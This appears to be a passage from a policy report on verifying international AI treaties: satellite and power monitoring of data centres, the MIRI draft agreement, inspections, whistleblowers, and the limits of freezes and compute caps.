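Changes in power use might help to distinguish training from inference, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to disguise its work. An observer would also need detailed measurements, which are hard to get without access. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the work a party declares, accounting for everything its known data centres do, and finding any hidden ones. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to their main methods, which include monitoring devices on or near the chips, interviews with staff, and intelligence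 work such as spying and intercepting communications.

Spies or intercepted messages could reveal a forbidden training run that no photograph would show. But a government cannot count on having a source in the right company, and an accusation based on a source's information may expose the source.

### Dispersed chips, better methods and copied models

Developers do not have to keep all their chips in one place. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers have found ways to reduce how much data the sites must exchange. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical training run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites of 5,000, with each site drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They note that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford a 30 percent cost penalty.

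Spreading the chips across several sites would require good connections between them, and more people would know about the sites, giving intelligence agencies more chances to learn of the project. Companies are still building larger and larger single sites, which suggests that concentrating chips remains more convenient, but a government trying to avoid detection would accept some inconvenience.

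Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continued for two years, the 14 MW in the worked example would fall to about 0.6 MW (14 ÷ 3² ÷ 1.6²). Any fixed limit in a treaty would therefore permit more capable models each year, and lowering it to compensate would cover sites too small to find from orbit.

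The same improvements also let the developers with the most chips build still more capable models. Watching the largest sites might therefore remain useful for much longer if an agreement aimed only to restrain the most advanced models at any given time. It would not be enough if the concern was a fixed level of ability, because smaller developers' models would eventually reach it.

Watching for large training runs also misses copied models. The weights of a large model fit on ordinary storage devices, so a state that steals or downloads them does not need to build the data centre that produced them. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, and small models already run on a laptop. Adapting a copied model through further training takes much less computing than creating it. If the danger came from an already widely available model, governments might also have to monitor inference,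 on computers that satellites could not identify.

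## Whether an AI agreement could rely on protected unilateral monitoring

At least one draft treaty on AI already contains versions of the three verification paragraphs in the 1972 arms treaties. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states could join.

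The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the earlier worked example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

### What the draft protects and what else it requires

Under Article X of the draft, each party would monitor the others with its own technical means, within international law. It would not interfere with the other parties' means or deliberately conceal things from them. Scher and colleagues took this language from the ABM Treaty, but their draft has no equivalent of the treaty's exemption for current construction practices.

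In 1972 these paragraphs were almost the whole of verification. In the draft they are a small part of it, alongside several more intrusive obligations:

- Within 120 days, each party moves every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and gives an international body a register of them.
- Inspectors, cameras and power measurements check continuously what the chips in those facilities are doing. If nobody can verify a chip's use, the operator must switch it off.
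- Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.
- Parties ban research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and let foreign officials interview researchers.
- Parties protect people who report violations and offer them asylum.
- Inspectors can visit a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year in each country.

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that national technical means "would not be sufficient for detecting all dangerous violations", so they add informants and inspections.

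A council must approve each inspection of a suspected site by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation. But if one country hid a data centre and vetoed the inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and on informants.

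### What the right to watch would cover

The ABM Treaty did not define national technical means. The draft defines them as satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery and other remote-sensing capabilities. Other writers on AI agreements use the phrase differently. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) stays close to the 1972 sense and applies the phrase to technologies that a state owns and uses from a distance. Baker was later the lead author of the six-layer proposal discussed below.

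| Method | 1972 sense | Scher and colleagues' draft | Wasil and colleagues | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Intercepted signals | Included | Included | Not listed | Communications listed separately |
| Breaking into computers | Not considered | Included | Possibly, to obtain electricity data | Not listed |
| Customs and payment records | Not included | Not listed | Included | Trade monitoring listed separately |
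| Informants | Probably excluded | Protected by separate rules | Included | Listed separately |

Satellite monitoring would present no legal difficulty. Intercepting signals would be lawful on the same terms as in 1972, provided the receiver was outside the other state. But it would yield less, because a data centre sends most of its traffic through cables, whereas a missile on a test flight broadcasts its measurements. Tapping a cable inside the other country would raise the same legal problem as hiding a device near a test range there.

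Cyber intrusion is the most valuable addition to the list and the hardest to fit into the old clause. Someone with access to a developer's network could see what a training run was doing, which no satellite can. But the condition after the definition requires parties to monitor in keeping with international law, and states have not agreed on whether it is lawful to break into a foreign computer just to copy information. The draft may therefore rule out cyber intrusion even though its definition lists it.

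If an agreement protected such intrusions, a government that removed foreign spying software from its own network might be interfering with another party's national technical means. Scher and colleagues presumably do not want this, since they also call for better security at AI developers to prevent theft. An intruder who can read the records of a training run may also be able to copy the finished model.

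The draft also makes intrusions more alarming because, as a last resort, it allows parties to sabotage forbidden AI development with cyber operations or military force. An operator who finds foreign software in a data centre may not be able to tell whether it is meant to monitor the chips or disable them. A new agreement would do better to leave cyber intrusion off the list of protected methods. Governments would still use it, as they kept using human spies after 1972, but they would have no treaty right to non-interference.

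Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers as national technical means. This is a sensible way to classify methods, but it would cause trouble in a treaty, because arresting an informant could then count as interference. Few governments would give foreign informants that kind of immunity. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by writing separate rules for whistleblowers. Their draft forbids retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, and extends protection to relatives.

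Whistleblowing is also less unilateral than its classification implies. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. A government could offer similar rewards to foreigners, but it could not stop their employer from watching them or cutting off their communications. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers as a remedy, but holding them on another state's territory would require that state's cooperation.

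### Which equipment needs protection, and from whom

Satellites that photograph data centres or measure their heat are the most obvious candidates for protected monitoring. Dazzling a camera for a few minutes would do little to hide a large building, because the satellite could photograph it on the next pass. Interference would do more damage to heat measurements, since an observer would need several months of them to estimate how much computing a site had done. A laser or jammer that operated on every pass could spoil the whole series.

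Much of what outsiders know about data centres comes from commercial images. The draft covers hired satellites slightly better than the 1972 text did, because it applies to capabilities that parties "employ", whether or not they own the equipment. It does not address a government that orders its own satellite companies to stop selling pictures of its data centres. Such an order would leave the satellites working, so it would fall more naturally under the ban on concealment than under the ban on interference.

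Cameras and power meters inside a data centre would need protection too, but they are not remote sensing. The draft covers them in its article on chip use, mainly by requiring tamper-proof equipment.

A more serious gap is that the paragraph on interference binds only the parties themselves, whereas the article on training obliges each party to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from breaking the limits. The difference would hardly have mattered in 1972, because the Soviet state owned its missile fields. But private companies own many of the largest AI data centres, so a new clause should also require governments to prevent interference by companies.

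The clause would also bind only the states that joined the agreement. Russia has destroyed a satellite in a test, and if it did not join, it would have no obligations under the clause. Scher and colleagues hope for nearly universal membership, which would reduce the problem, but a first agreement between only the United States and China would not.

### Deliberate concealment in a private building

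Missile silos are visible from above unless someone covers them, but AI chips are always indoors, and their owners keep many details secret from competitors. A ban on concealment therefore has to distinguish ordinary business secrecy from attempts to defeat verification.

| Practice | Ordinary reason for it | Deliberate concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting chips under a roof | They need shelter and cooling | No |
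| Building the substation indoors | Weather, noise or local habit | Not without other evidence |
| Buying land through a shell company | Hiding plans from competitors and sellers | Depends on the purpose |
| Encrypting traffic between sites | Protecting customers and models | Hard to show |
| Releasing waste heat into a lake | Cheap cooling | Only if the purpose was to hide the heat |
| Disguising a data centre as a warehouse | None that is obvious | Yes, if a limit applies to it |

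The judgements in the table follow the 1972 test, under which a measure was prohibited only if it impeded verification and was intended to conceal. That test was difficult to apply to shelters over Minuteman silos, and it would be harder to apply to AI companies because they usually have a plausible commercial reason for such measures. Encryption would revive the SALT II argument over telemetry. A developer could truthfully say that it encrypts data to keep thieves from copying its models, even if the encryption also hid a forbidden training run.

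The missing exemption for existing practices would have a limited effect, because an old building with an indoor substation would still not be *deliberate* concealment. Without the exemption, though, a party could demand changes to buildings that companies had designed long before the agreement. If negotiators restored it, they would have to decide whose practices counted. The 1972 exemption covered two governments' shipyards and missile bases, whereas an AI agreement would cover many companies whose designs differ and change whenever new chips need different cooling.

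A baseline would therefore work better as a record of individual sites than as a general exemption. The draft's register would list the location, number and type of chips in each group, but not the design of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking designs during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants, but that requires inspectors. A government that refused them could instead announce when a large data centre was about to get its roof, so that the other side could photograph the interior first. This would be a small cooperative measure, like the open roofs in the INF Treaty.

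For the largest sites, the parties could also ban concealment that impedes verification, whatever its purpose, as SALT II did for shelters over missile silos. An AI agreement could require any new data centre above a certain size to keep its cooling equipment in view. The draft goes partway by asking parties not to mix AI chips with unrelated computers in declared facilities. It also has a separate rule against hiding or splitting up chips to escape the register, whether or not this impedes satellite observation.

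### What the nuclear record says about outside monitoring

Baker gives the best historical argument that states would accept a non-interference clause. National technical means were the only formal means of verification in the first US–Soviet nuclear agreements, which suggests to him that states are "relatively open" to them. He also quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, who recalled that non-interference was one of the earliest and easiest points to agree on.

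This is good evidence that states would accept such monitoring, but weaker evidence that it would work. Baker points out that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union is widely thought to have tried to keep forces far above the limits of any arms treaty they both ratified. Outside monitoring was therefore never tested against the large-scale cheating it was supposed to catch. American satellites may have deterred the Soviet Union from cheating, or it may not have wanted to cheat.

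Unilateral monitoring worked less well under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's first inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and experts whom Baker cites believe the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find any secret ones. Iraq then came close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. Foreign governments understood how close only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A secret AI project could likewise occupy an ordinary-looking building or part of a declared site. It could also leave less evidence, because inspectors can detect radiation from uranium and plutonium in samples, whereas chips leave no comparable trace once removed.

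After Iraq, states gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure under the strengthened system, though it has faced few serious attempts at cheating.

### Inspectors, chips and people

None of these proposals relies on satellites alone. Baker favours checks that use mechanisms built into AI chips, such as a record of activity that nobody can alter without leaving signs. Verifiers would still have to confirm that the mechanisms were present and working, and he expects this to require inspections.

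Baker and colleagues later expanded this into six layers of verification for agreements on computing that uses thousands of chips over several months:

1. security features inside the chips;
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things such as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence activities.

Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that verification need not fail if one layer does. They count satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too limited to complete any part of the task or clearly possible to evade. Satellite images can still force a cheater to take risks. A government that hides a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there, and someone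 at the company might reveal it.

The first three layers could probably be circumvented until researchers had solved several technical problems. Precise measurements could also require millions of devices, one for every chip. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small, loyal and closely watched team. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. A project that needed hundreds of staff would be hard to keep secret, but as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know about it.

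Scher and colleagues would begin with on-site inspectors because they do not trust today's chips to report on themselves. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, plus time to install them. After that, remote checks might replace some of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track chips from the factory supports the same approach, since inspectors need to know where the chips are.

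Intrusive checks on a data centre could expose military secrets, customers' data and models that cost a great deal to train. Baker answers that states accepted comparable risks in nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and New START inspectors counted warheads under a cover. The comparison supports disclosing where data centres are, but is less convincing for checking how they are used. Inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how they worked, but to check a training run, a verifier has to learn something about the computation itself. Baker acknowledges that his optimism depends on developing inspection methods that protect secrets, and two years later Baker and colleagues listed many of the technical problems as unsolved.

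One response is to start with what states will accept. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means a valuable starting point. Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which the United States and China first monitor AI development and make limited declarations, then exchange the locations and capacities of data centres, and only later agree on limits and full verification. They acknowledge that the political will for their final agreement doesn't yet exist.

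Baker also supports building up verification gradually, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. But 16 years passed between the signing of the ABM Treaty and the first inspections under the INF Treaty, and an AI agreement might not have that long. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, it will fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in five years. A first agreement that used only outside monitoring would need a date for revising its limits, and preferably a commitment to negotiate access before then.

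### A freeze on very large data centres

The closest AI equivalent of the 1972 launcher freeze would be a ban on new data centres above a set size, for example 100 MW of IT power. Satellites can find sites of this size, and construction takes long enough to give analysts several chances to see them. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for international verification of groups of 10,000 chips or more.

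The limit should apply to power, which outsiders can estimate more directly than the number of chips. But Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so a site that appears to use 130 MW might use only 93 MW and be legal under a 100 MW limit. An accuser would want an estimate of at least 140 MW to be confident of a violation, so a cheater might exceed the limit by up to 40 percent without much danger. Under the standard of adequate verification, that is probably tolerable at one site, but less so if a party did it at every site.

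The parties would also need an agreed list of existing and unfinished sites. In 1972 the United States relied on its own count of Soviet launchers, but the same approach would be risky for data centres because public trackers have only partly mapped them. A declaration like the one in SALT II would set the starting point without inspections. Parties should also declare large empty industrial buildings that already have a strong power supply, because a company can convert one quickly, as xAI did for Colossus 1.

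With that list and the three paragraphs, outside monitoring could support such a freeze. But the freeze would restrain AI development less than one might expect from the number of buildings. Replacing H100s with the newest Nvidia chips from the earlier comparison would give a site about 65 percent more computing capacity for the same power (14 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 1.65), much as engineers fitted better missiles into silos of the same size. A party could also legally build many 90 MW sites and connect them. The freeze might slow the largest projects and give each side some assurance about the other, but it would not cap what either could train.

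### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute addresses governments' concerns more directly, but it is much harder to check. The table uses calculations by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their maximum speed. The same chips take 100 times as long to perform 10²⁶ FLOP as 10²⁴.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Scher and colleagues' rating of satellite and aerial images |
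|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Not marked as useful |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Not marked as useful |

Their rating for 10,000 chips looks generous if images are the only evidence, because a site of that size resembles hundreds of ordinary data centres. They expect intelligence services to find such sites by combining images with electricity data, sales records and human sources.

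Satellites help less as the compute cap gets stricter. A hidden site would need about 3,200 chips to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and their power draw of over 4 MW might attract attention. It would need only 32 chips to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Scher and colleagues chose the lower cap to leave a margin of safety as training methods improve, but this makes their agreement depend heavily on inspectors and informants.

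Known sites are an even bigger problem. Outsiders could rule out a breach at a data centre only if it was too small to reach the cap in the time available. Any site large enough for satellites to find reliably could reach the cap, and photographs would not show whether it had. At the speeds in the table, Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes.

Baker and colleagues consider measurements of a site's overall power use too coarse to fill this gap. Scher and colleagues mention a simpler safeguard, connecting chips with cables too slow for training but fast enough for inference. Inspectors would have to check the cables. Verifying a cap on training compute therefore requires access to the data centre, or trustworthy equipment inside it, even if no party has secret sites.

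### A ban on a capability

Governments might prefer to directly ban the models they fear, such as one that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a developer releases such a model to the public, a foreign government can do some outside monitoring without inspectors by testing it as a customer. But the developer can train the public version to refuse dangerous requests and keep an unrestricted version for itself or its government.

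Observers outside the building cannot tell what an unreleased model can do, and an agreement could not count on spies or informants to find out. Access would not fully solve the problem either. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capabilities than compute, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft agreement lets an international body test the models that parties declare and lower the compute limits if the results are worrying.

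Instead of a direct ban, the draft has the parties presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence, whatever the model can actually do. SALT II had a similar rule for counting missiles with multiple warheads, which worked without inspectors because radars could follow the flight test that triggered it. The training run that would trigger the AI rule takes place indoors, so it couldn't be observed this way.
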